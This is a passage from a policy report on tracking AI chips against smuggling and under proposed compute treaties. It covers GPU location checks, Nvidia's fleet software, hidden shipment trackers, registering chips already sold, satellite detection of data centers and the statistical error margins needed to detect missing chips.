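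The program was tested on 24 rented H200s, with two starting numbers and ten runs for each. A single run matched the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs matched it every time. This is promising, but 24 GPUs is a very small sample compared with the millions a register would hold, and nobody yet knows whether the fingerprints survive years of heat and several moves.

The length of the calculation is another difficulty. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so if an owner could speed it up by just 1 percent, perhaps by overclocking the GPU, they would save 29 milliseconds. At 200 km per millisecond, that is enough to hide 2,900 km each way, more than the distance from Singapore to southern China.

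Alpay and Alpay also use a physical fingerprint, and argue that it prevents a nearby proxy from answering for a distant GPU. In the B200 test, however, the replies used to calculate the 44 km figure came from a network port on the host machine, not from the GPU. A dishonest host could perhaps leave a computer in the declared place to answer the timing messages while a GPU elsewhere supplied the fingerprint. A secure check would need the timed reply to include the fingerprint.

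### Nvidia's location software

By late 2025 Nvidia had privately demonstrated a location feature. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* described it as an optional software update that would use communication delay and the GPUs' confidential-computing features. In December Nvidia announced the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, as opt-in software that customers install themselves, mainly to monitor the health of their GPUs.

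The service is now generally available and free. A small program on each server sends readings to Nvidia's cloud, and the GPUs' signed identity checks run daily or on demand. Not every generation can take part fully, according to Nvidia:

| Generation | Examples | Runs Fleet Intelligence | Signed identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Not listed | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200, H20 | Yes | No |
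| Blackwell | B200, B300 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | Newest generation | Yes | Yes |

The signed check therefore does not cover the H100s and H200s in many of the smuggling cases. This seems to be a limit of the service rather than of the chips, because researchers have demonstrated a rudimentary location check on H100s. Without the signature, Nvidia depends on what the owner's server reports about itself.

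There is little public information on the feature's accuracy. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, compares the delay estimate to ordinary internet-address geolocation, which usually gets the country right but is much less reliable for cities. A smuggler can defeat that kind of geolocation by routing traffic through another country, so the comparison doesn't show how well the feature would work against someone trying to fool it.

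On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, as Megaspeed does. The software remains voluntary for other customers. It covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time, about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted worldwide. The system combines server readings with delay measurements to assess whether the chips are at authorized locations, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports.

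The requirement is a real change because smugglers would never have volunteered. But it would not have applied to Hao Global, an American company that never ran a cloud. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that the software only monitors chips, so Nvidia could not switch off a chip it found in the wrong country, although it could probably use the data to work out how the chip got there.

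Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who say that Google's parent, Alphabet, already uses something similar to locate TPUs across its data centers and protect them from theft. This is easier than tracking chips sold to others, since Google controls the chips, the servers and the network, and has no reason to falsify the location data.

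### Trackers hidden in shipments

American investigators have another way to track chips when they can't respond to a location check. The Nation's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), citing Reuters, reported that the authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments they considered likely to reach China. Law enforcement agencies have tracked controlled goods such as airplane parts this way for decades.

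One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers. Some were about the size of a smartphone. Trackers can help build a criminal case by showing the route a crate took after it left the declared buyer, which neither a sales record nor a delay check can do. Reuters could not find out how often investigators had used them.

Smugglers already knew about the hidden trackers. One person in the trade had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing them from Dell and Supermicro servers. Hidden trackers work best when few people expect them, so putting one in every shipment would make them less effective, because every smuggler would learn to search for them.

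Trackers also follow the box they are attached to rather than the chips inside. If a reseller takes eight accelerators out of a server in Malaysia and leaves the server behind, the tracker stays in Malaysia. Each tracker needs a battery and someone to monitor its signal, and the invented country's 500,000 new chips a year would fill 62,500 eight-chip servers, far too many for investigators to follow one by one. Trackers suit shipments that already look suspicious, perhaps because the register lists a buyer with no data center.

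### The dispute over back doors

China's government has treated location checks as a security threat. In the summer of 2025, it summoned Nvidia officials over alleged "tracking functions" in the H20, which Nvidia denied, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China*. Nvidia said its chips have no back doors (hidden ways in for outsiders) or kill switches (ways to disable the chips remotely). When it announced its fleet software that December, Nvidia repeated the denial and added that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology.

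That is consistent with selling location software, because the customer installs the program and anyone can read its source code. But Nvidia now requires foreign neoclouds to use tracking, so the argument that it is the customer's own choice no longer applies to them.

Proponents reply that a location check needs neither a back door nor a kill switch. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) contrasts it with the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device whose built-in back door let officials read private data. The location check shows only that a certain chip answered a landmark server and how quickly. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that verification "doesn't really add a new attack surface", whereas a system that shut chips down outside an approved area could add one.

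This distinction is sound, but foreign buyers have some reason to fear that location checks will lead to kill switches. Brass and Aarne's 2024 paper mentions that regulators might one day remotely lock chips in restricted places. Reuters reported that Bill Foster, an American congressman who supports location checks, originally wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Even a plain location check carries a small security risk, since any program that answers messages from outside can have bugs.

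How much privacy is lost depends largely on what else the software collects. A delay check alone reveals the chip's region but nothing about what the chip is doing. Fleet Intelligence also reports power use, temperature, errors and how busy each GPU is, and a competitor could use that data to guess when a company was training a large model. A government that wanted only the location could ask for much less data.

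The industry also objects to the cost and to lost sales. In July 2025 trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "burdensome", and in March 2026 the association called them "potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm this. The H100 demonstration also makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend, at least for country-level checks on chips whose owners cooperate.

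Lost sales are a more serious worry. Foreign customers might turn to Huawei if they come to see American chips as surveillance devices, although Huawei's chips are still weaker and scarcer. Burga argues that location checks could instead increase sales, because the United States could allow more exports to partly trusted countries if it could see that the chips stayed there. Neither side has much evidence yet, but the neoclouds' reaction to Nvidia's new requirement may provide some.

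### When a chip does not answer

Even if every chip were enrolled, some would send no signal to the server on any given day. A chip that sends no signal may have burned out, or it may be in a warehouse, behind a new firewall, or diverted to Shenzhen. Only a visit or some other physical evidence can distinguish these cases, because the server receives nothing in any of them.

Chips that do not respond to location checks should count as unverified in the balance, like boxed servers, rather than missing. Suppose 1 percent of the invented country's 1,400,000 chips, or 14,000, have not responded for a month. That is more than nine times the 1,500 that inspectors could not explain. If all 14,000 were reported as a discrepancy, the real loss would be hard to distinguish from chips that are offline because of broken network cables or delayed building work.

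The silent chips are still the best ones to check. If the 1,500 missing chips are among them, they make up 10.7 percent of the group, and 27 random checks would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Sampling from the whole country would take 2,795 checks for the same chance. The smaller sample is enough only if the smugglers haven't copied any keys, and older chips that can't sign a reply would still need ordinary sampling.

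Some of the 27 might not require a trip. IAPS suggests asking the owner to deliver a particular chip to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, which leaves little time to bring back a chip that was diverted to China. It also describes live video tours in which the auditor tells staff which rack to open and gives them a code to hold up, because AI can now generate convincing fake footage. Chips that the owner reports as broken need the same checks. They can still be taken to an embassy, where staff can check their markings and look for signs of tampering.

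## Chips sold before any register existed

Inspections and location checks both start from a list of chips. Companies have already bought many millions of accelerators that are not on any common list, so anyone setting up a register would first have to find them.

In the balance, these chips are the opening stock. Suppose the invented country's figure of 1,000,000 was an underestimate that missed 40,000 chips in undeclared buildings. The book stock at the end of the year would still be 1,400,000, the inspectors would still find 1,388,000, and the discrepancy would still be 12,000. The hidden chips would be absent from every later balance too, until someone found them or they became too old to matter.

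If the estimate was too high and the country really had 960,000, inspectors would find 1,348,000 chips and report 52,000 missing, of which 40,000 never existed. They could end the false alarm by starting the next year from their own count, but that would also write off any chips smugglers took before the register opened.

### Who owns the existing stock

The most detailed public estimate of who owns the world's AI chips is Epoch AI's, which Koopmanschap and Barten used for their figure of 20.2 million. They call these chips, but the unit is H100-equivalents. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25 percent of the world total, which gives a total of about 20 million in the same unit. The parts also add up:

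| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 million | 71% |
| CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs | 0.85 million | 4% |
| xAI, an AI developer now owned by SpaceX | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Others and unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |

The top three rows add up to 15.7 million, which Koopmanschap and Barten describe as traced to an owning company. The 20.2 million can be compared only roughly with counts of physical chips, such as the 10 million in Shavit's estimate or the 100,000 GPUs running Fleet Intelligence.

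The difference is largest for China. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, which count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. The H20s alone outnumber the 1.12 million in the table, so an inspector who took that figure as the number of physical chips in China would look for far too few.

A true count has to be estimated from other figures. Huang said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data explains that he counted the two dies in each Blackwell separately, so the 6 million Blackwells were 3 million accelerators. Google received roughly 2 million TPUs in each of 2024 and 2025. With the H20s, the total is about 12.5 million chips, excluding A100s and anything from Amazon, AMD or Huawei.

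Huang's numbers also allow a rare test of Epoch AI's model, which had estimated 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The model's total is only about 2 percent too low because its errors nearly cancel out. A register that started from these estimates would make 300,000 Hoppers appear to be missing and leave 460,000 Blackwells unrecorded.

### How Epoch AI assigns chips to owners

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data estimates each company's share from revenue and spending, without following individual chips. It starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue. It divides that half using analysts' estimates, which put Microsoft at about 21 percent of the revenue and Amazon and Google at about 8 percent each. It then adjusts the shares to fit what each company spends on equipment. For 2025, this raises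 Meta's share from 11 to about 13 percent.

Big buyers also pay less per chip. If they make up half the market and get 10 percent off a price of $100, they pay $90 while the average price is $95, so they get about 5.6 percent more chips per dollar than average. Epoch AI raises its chip counts for big buyers by 3 to 6 percent for this reason.

CoreWeave's GPU count can be estimated from its power capacity. The company reported 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later, or 1,472 watts for each added GPU. In 2025 it reported only its capacity, which rose by 490 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates how much power each newer GPU model needs and concludes that CoreWeave installed about 247,000 more GPUs.

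These are sensible ways to estimate market shares, but a register could not use the estimates as entries. Even Nvidia, in its annual report, calls its figure for revenue from indirect customers "an estimation" based on purchase orders, product specifications and other data.

Most of the uncertainty lies in the "Others" row. It includes dozens of neoclouds, government-backed projects in countries such as France and Singapore, and Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that diverted chips came from this group and not from the largest buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace much of the 4.5 million outside the 15.7 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Their guess is plausible, but they give no calculation for it.

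### A named owner is not a known location

Epoch AI's ownership data do not show where the chips are. Microsoft may keep its chips in any of dozens of countries, and a register must record the specific building so that inspectors know where to go.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that the facilities Epoch AI had identified held 15 percent of the stock, a figure that is now out of date. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. The researchers have made fast progress using permits, company documents and satellite images, but the location of more than half of the computing power is still not public.

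The mapped sites are also very large. According to Epoch AI, 99 of them have a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, an average of about 206 megawatts each. Smaller sites are more numerous and harder to find, so raising the coverage from 44 to 88 percent would require mapping far more than another 86 sites.

Some chips that have been sold are not in a data center yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were running, assuming that installation takes three months. The other 4 million would be in server factories, trucks and warehouses. An opening count would have to include these 4 million, which are more than everything in the "Others" row.

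Even at a well-known site, it can be unclear which company should declare the chips. At Stargate Abilene, a data center in Texas, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, two other companies own or partly own the site, and OpenAI uses the computing power. Epoch AI assigns the chips to Oracle. A register would need to assign chips by the same rule at every site, or some chips could be declared twice and others not at all.

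### Records that could narrow the gap

Sales records are the obvious place to start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that governments collect several years of these records from chip designers, server makers and distributors, and compare them with what owners declare. It argues that even a secret government project probably bought its chips through ordinary channels at some point. Tracing chips should go quickly at first, because seven companies hold 78 percent of the computing power and can list their own serial numbers. It would be much slower among resellers, where a record may lead to a company like Hao Global that no longer has the chips.

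Warranty and support data could show which buyers never ask for help. IAPS cites a replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, so a company with 10,000 accelerators would send back about 45 annually. If it sent back none, the vendor would have good reason to ask where the accelerators were. Company-1's 80,000 chips should have produced about 360 returns a year. The test is weaker for small buyers, and some honest buyers keep their own spares or use an outside repair firm.

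Customs data can check a whole country's declaration. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a database, launched in October 2026, that uses customs and production records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The Chinese share is nearly double the 5.5 percent in the ownership data. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips raises the ownership figure to about 9 percent, close to the customs-based estimate, although the two sources cover different periods. But World Trade Atlas, a trade-data website, warns that customs codes cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs. The codes also don't show who has the chips now.

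None of these records covers every owner, so owners would also have to declare their chips. Scher and colleagues set the threshold for declaring at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Declarations are most useful when owners know that the government already has seller records but don't know which ones. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy broken chips cheaply and certify their destruction.

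### Moving the chips to fewer places

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further and propose consolidating chips. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. Large data centers would stay in place and receive cameras and inspectors, while clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to shared sites.

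| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for registration | Time the cluster needs to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 731 days |

The deadlines closely match the last column, so authorities would find each cluster at about the time it could finish a forbidden run. The deadlines work only if the clusters run separately. Ten clusters of 1,000 chips training one model together could reach the limit in little more than a day, well before the deadline on day 10.

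Scher and colleagues expect authorities to register most chips quickly because most are in large clusters. They base this on a size distribution fitted to the data in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Public sources tend to miss small clusters, so small clusters may hold more chips than Scher and colleagues estimate.

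The first day would also require extensive preparation. The plan assumes that governments are monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the treaty takes effect, and it calls for sending staff to the major data centers immediately to stop owners from removing chips. But an owner who followed the negotiations would have had months to remove them.

Requiring owners to move their chips into large data centers would be disproportionate if the only goal were to enforce export controls. A milder version from Scher and Thiergart would offer universities and small companies tax incentives to move their chips. This would reduce the number of places to inspect without forcing anyone to move, but owners with diverted chips to hide would not take the offer.

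### Looking for hidden sites

Inspectors would have to physically find any chips missing from the records. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones.

The main clue to a hidden AI data center is its cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt data center can fit in about 2,000 square meters, but it needs large cooling towers or water chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. But a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

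Electricity use becomes less distinctive in the same way. A data center draws a steady load day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could visit every site above 10 megawatts, but they could hardly visit every site above 0.1 megawatts. They would also need the utility's records, which would not include an owner with its own generator.

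The 10-megawatt limit is based on one small open project, Joshua Clymer's data center classifier. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites, because a method that finds half of such sites would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time.

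Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the number comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the sites in the sample were not trying to hide. They say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the operators actively conceal them. The roughly one million H100-equivalents that they think might remain unaccounted for would fill 10 to 100 sites of that size.

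### Chips first or data centers first

This difficulty is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips rather than data centers. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a government could easily hide it. Clymer's sample provides no evidence about sites of that size. Scher and Thiergart add that more than 80 percent of data-center electricity goes to work other than AI, and that some data centers run classified government networks, which could make inspections politically difficult.

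The case for chip accounting is strong for new chips, which an accountant can follow from the factory. It is weaker for chips sold before a register existed, because they have already left the narrow supply chain where chips are easiest to track. If 5,000 old H100s were sold through a shell company that has since dissolved, their serial numbers would identify them but wouldn't show where they are. Someone would have to find the building that houses them or a person who has worked there.

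Chip records still help direct that search. If sales records show that 30,000 accelerators went to buyers who cannot produce them, investigators know how many chips are missing, which models they are, and who last had them. With a satellite survey alone, investigators would not know when to stop looking. Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement would benefit from monitoring both chips and construction. In 2024 they also recommended that governments closely track resales of H100s throughout 2025. Such tracking would have made the opening stock much easier to establish, but the diversion cases suggest that nobody did it thoroughly.

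### How quickly old chips stop mattering

An alternative is to wait, because the old stock is shrinking as a share of the total. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If that continues, the whole stock also grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the share held by chips sold before the register opened is:

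**old share after n years = 1 ÷ 2.5ⁿ**

Old chips keep a much larger share of total computing power if growth slows. In a stock that has been growing 2.5-fold a year, about 60 percent of the computing power is less than a year old. If sales then grew only 1.5-fold, the next year's sales would equal 0.6 × 1.5 = 90 percent of the old stock, and the old chips' share would be 1 ÷ 1.9, or 53 percent. The table assumes that nobody retires any chips.

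| Yearly growth in sales | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 40% | 16% | 6% | 1% |
| 1.5-fold | 53% | 31% | 19% | 8% |
| None | 63% | 45% | 36% | 25% |

These are shares of computing power, but the balance counts whole chips. Old chips remain a larger share of the count because each new chip is more powerful. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in computing power but grew only about 65 percent in number.

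Chips sold before the register existed will become a smaller share of the total faster as they retire. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at 3 to 6 years, so most of the chips in use at the end of 2026 would retire between about 2029 and 2032. But demand for older GPUs is strong enough that Epoch AI assumes CoreWeave will retire none in 2026. Retired chips also often still work, and their owners may sell them to buyers who never register them.

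The main objection to waiting is that better algorithms make old chips more useful. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year, so a task that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. At that rate, three years from now a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could do what takes 270,000 today. Over the same three years, its share of the world's computing power would fall to about a sixteenth of what it is now.

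How much the old stock matters therefore depends on the register's purpose. If the aim is to keep one country's AI behind another's, the falling share is the better guide, since whoever has the most computing power also benefits from the new algorithms. If the aim is to stop anyone building a model with a particular dangerous ability, the hidden cluster becomes a greater threat each year.

A chip's usefulness for running models can differ from its usefulness for training them. ChinaTalk notes that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running a finished model, although it counts as only a fraction of an H100. But the newest chips seem to be improving fastest at this work. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power overall. Old chips also use more electricity for the same result, which matters to a cloud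 company but perhaps not to a government with a secret project.

An agreement could also keep the old chips from shrinking as a share of the world's supply. The proposals by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues both include limits on chip production. If production stopped completely, the old chips would remain the world's entire supply, and at a failure rate of 0.45 percent a year, about 98 percent of them would still work after five years.

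## What error margin makes the accounting meaningful

Even if a register covered every chip, some would be missing from their listed sites on any given day, because servers are in transit and clerks make mistakes. The acceptable error depends on the quantity of concern, which is the smallest number of missing chips the system must detect. An error of 5,000 chips hardly matters if the system only has to detect a loss of 100,000, but it makes the accounts useless for detecting a loss of 1,000.

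### How many missing chips matter

For nuclear inspections, the IAEA calls 8 kilograms of plutonium a "significant quantity" because it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb from that much. Nobody can calculate an equivalent quantity for chips, because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a certain size, and the limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, finishing a training run in 90 days would take about 130 chips at the lowest limit and 130,000 at the highest.

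The smallest candidate for the error margin is 16 H100-equivalents, the cluster size above which Scher and colleagues would require monitoring. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10²² operations, the point at which their draft treaty would require approval for a training run, and two years to reach its outright limit of 10²⁴. By their reckoning, then, a cluster this small is probably not dangerous. They chose the number partly because very few individuals own that many H100s and partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find.

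A loss of 10,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for a serious secret project. A site with that many chips is about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, and in four months it could do 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty. In the same time, 100,000 H100-equivalents could do 10²⁷ operations, the highest limit in any of the four proposals.

The largest candidate for the smallest diversion the accounting should detect is 660,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Diversion on that scale changes how much computing power a country has, which is what export controls are mainly meant to prevent. But a system that could detect only diversions that large would have missed the Supermicro case, which accounts for at most 141,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list. For catching smugglers,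 a threshold between 10,000 and 100,000 seems more sensible.

Any number governments choose will go out of date. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a quantity of concern set at 10,000 today should drop to about 3,300 next year and 370 in three years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Their draft treaty would therefore let the head of its technical body change the monitored cluster size immediately, for up to 30 days, before member governments had to agree.

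Training across several sites also lowers the number of missing chips an inspector can safely ignore. An inspector who ignored any owner missing fewer than 10,000 chips could overlook a project spread over ten smaller sites. A national or worldwide balance works better because it counts missing chips wherever they are. It would not help with gaming cards, because most registers would leave them out. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these cards to become more useful as training needs less bandwidth.

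Inspectors also have to convert computing power into a number of chips. A loss of 10,000 H100-equivalents could be 10,000 H100s, about 4,000 B200s or about 67,000 H20s. Inspectors can do this conversion chip by chip if the register records each chip's model. If it records only totals, they should assume that the newest chips are missing.

Setting the quantity of concern at whatever the accounts can already detect risks missing diversions that matter. The IAEA once did something similar, according to Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005). When it could not reliably detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium at large plants, it adopted a looser goal based on what its measurements could achieve. That goal was realistic, but meeting it did little to show whether someone had taken enough plutonium for a bomb.

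### The smallest detectable loss

Suppose no chips are missing and the discrepancy comes entirely from many small errors. Over repeated counts, the discrepancies would form a bell curve around zero. The standard error, σ, describes the width of the curve. An inspector who raises an alarm whenever the discrepancy exceeds 1.645σ would raise a false alarm in 5 percent of these counts.

Now suppose that M chips are missing. The curve keeps its shape but moves up by M. If M is exactly 1.645σ, the middle of the curve sits on the alarm limit, and the inspector notices the loss only half the time. To notice it 95 percent of the time, the middle has to be another 1.645σ higher:

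**smallest detectable loss = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ**

For any other loss M, the chance of an alarm is Φ(M/σ − 1.645), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For example, a loss of 2σ would raise an alarm about 64 percent of the time.

At a large plutonium plant, small measurement errors can hide large losses. Lyman describes an estimate by Marvin Miller of MIT for Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, which was designed to handle 800 metric tons of spent fuel a year. With a measurement error of 1 percent and one full inventory a year, the smallest detectable loss was 246 kilograms of plutonium, more than 30 times the significant quantity.

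For chips, the same formula gives the largest σ the accounts can have. The table uses the estimated world stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents.

| Quantity of concern (H100-equivalents) | What it stands for | Largest σ | σ as a share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | The smallest cluster that needs monitoring | 5 | 0.00002% |
| 10,000 | A secret training site | 3,040 | 0.015% |
| 100,000 | A very large secret project | 30,400 | 0.15% |
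| 660,000 | All estimated smuggling to China | 200,600 | 1% |

This σ has to cover errors in both the book stock and the physical count, so an accurate inspection can't make up for a poor production estimate.

The required accuracy also depends on how many false alarms the inspector will accept. *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015) reports that alarm limits in nuclear accounting usually lie between 2σ and 3σ. At 3σ, a false alarm happens about once in 740 balances, but the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect rises to about 4.6σ. Reliably detecting a loss of 10,000 chips would then require a σ of about 2,150 instead of 3,040.

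Percentages can make the accounts look better than they are. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold each year while the quantity of concern falls threefold each year, σ as a share of the stock has to shrink 7.5-fold annually. An accounting system that just met the target in its first year would miss it by a wide margin in its second unless it improved very quickly.

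### What outside estimates can detect

Public estimates of chip production are far less accurate than this. Suppose an inspector uses an Epoch AI sales estimate with the usual 90 percent interval, a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and raises an alarm if the estimate is more than 1.5 times what a country declares. The false-alarm rate is then 5 percent. The inspector has a 95 percent chance of raising an alarm only if the true number of chips is at least 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the declared number.

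Such an estimate could expose a government that declared less than about 44 percent of its chips. For the world's stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, it would reliably reveal a shortage only if about 11 million were missing.

Totals are usually more accurate. Epoch AI's combined figure for Nvidia's Hoppers and Blackwells, for example, was only about 2 percent too low. But even if σ for the world total were 2 percent, the smallest detectable loss would be 1.3 million H100-equivalents, twice the estimated total smuggled.

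That 2 percent may also make the method look more accurate than it is, since Nvidia publishes more than its competitors do. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. The following month, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. The difference of 1.1 million chips is about 730,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than the median estimate of all the AI compute smuggled to China in two years. If an inspector had used Epoch AI's estimate as Amazon's book stock, an accurate count would have looked like evidence of the largest diversion on record.

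Epoch AI's sales figures also include chips that owners have retired. This has little effect on an estimate of the world's computing power, because most chips are new. But in a balance that compares chips sold with chips in data centers, every retired chip would appear to be missing, just as a stolen one would.

Outside estimates are useful because they can show whether a declaration is roughly the right size, and they rely partly on evidence that the declaring government doesn't control. But they can't reveal the loss of 10,000 or 100,000 chips, so any system meant to detect losses of that size needs the manufacturers' own records.

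### Mistakes, delays and lies

The 3.29σ rule works best where many small, independent errors push a total up or down, which is roughly the case in production before chips have identifiers. In the earlier foundry example, detecting the 1,800 dies hidden by a false yield would require a σ of no more than 547 dies, so the yield of the 60,000 dies would have to be known to within about 0.9 of a percentage point.

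The rule fits serial-numbered chips badly because counting whole objects involves no measurement error. With σ = 0 in the formula, a single missing chip would be evidence of diversion, which is absurd in a country with 1,400,000 chips.

Errors in item accounts come from mistakes, delays and lies, and they don't follow a bell curve. A lost shipping file can remove 5,000 chips from the books at once, and finding it restores them all. Lies are worse because the liar chooses the size of the error. An owner who knows that inspectors react only to shortages above 5,000 can divert 4,900 chips. The owner can even bring the discrepancy back to zero by using replicas or chips borrowed from another site.

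Inspectors can pursue each missing accelerator because it has an identifier, a model and a last known holder, whereas they can't identify which 8 kilograms of plutonium are missing from a plant. The number of chips still unexplained after a fixed time, such as 60 days, is therefore a better measure than σ. What those chips have in common also matters. If 500 missing chips belong to 400 different owners, clerical error is a likely explanation. If all 500 went through the same reseller, an investigator should visit that reseller.

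The number of honest errors is hard to predict because no chip register has a track record, but repairs give some idea. At the rate of 0.45 percent a year that IAPS cites, a world stock of 20.2 million chips would need about 91,000 replacements a year. If owners failed to record just 11 percent of them, about 10,000 chips would falsely appear to be missing. Scher and colleagues would count broken chips as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. This would mean more paperwork for owners, but they could no longer explain a missing chip just by saying it broke.

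Military firearms show how badly a system of serial numbers can perform. In *Afghanistan Security* (2009), the US Government Accountability Office reported that the Defense Department lacked complete records for about 87,000, or 36 percent, of the 242,000 weapons it had bought and shipped for Afghan forces. The department could not supply serial numbers for about 46,000 of these. It had serial numbers for the other 41,000 but no reliable record of where those weapons had gone.

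Records are much easier to keep in a data center than in a war zone, so a chip register should be far more complete. But if even 1 percent of its records were incomplete, the invented country would have 14,000 doubtful chips, more than its original discrepancy of 12,000. A trial at a few large data centers would be the best way to measure the actual share of incomplete records, and it should come before anyone sets an alarm limit.

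### Dividing the world into areas

Inspectors can detect smaller losses by keeping separate accounts for countries, companies or sites. Suppose the error in the world total is 30,400 chips, and inspectors split the stock into 100 equal areas whose errors are independent. The squares of independent errors add up, so the error in each area is a tenth of the total:

30,400 ÷ √100 = 3,040

A theft of 10,000 chips would be too small to notice in the world total, but large enough to notice in one area's total if all the chips came from there.

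More areas also mean more false alarms. At a rate of 5 percent each, 100 areas would produce about five false alarms in every round of balances, and a round without any would be very rare. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a round at 5 percent, the limit in each area would have to rise from 1.645σ to about 3.28σ. The smallest detectable loss in an area would then rise from 10,000 chips to about 15,000.

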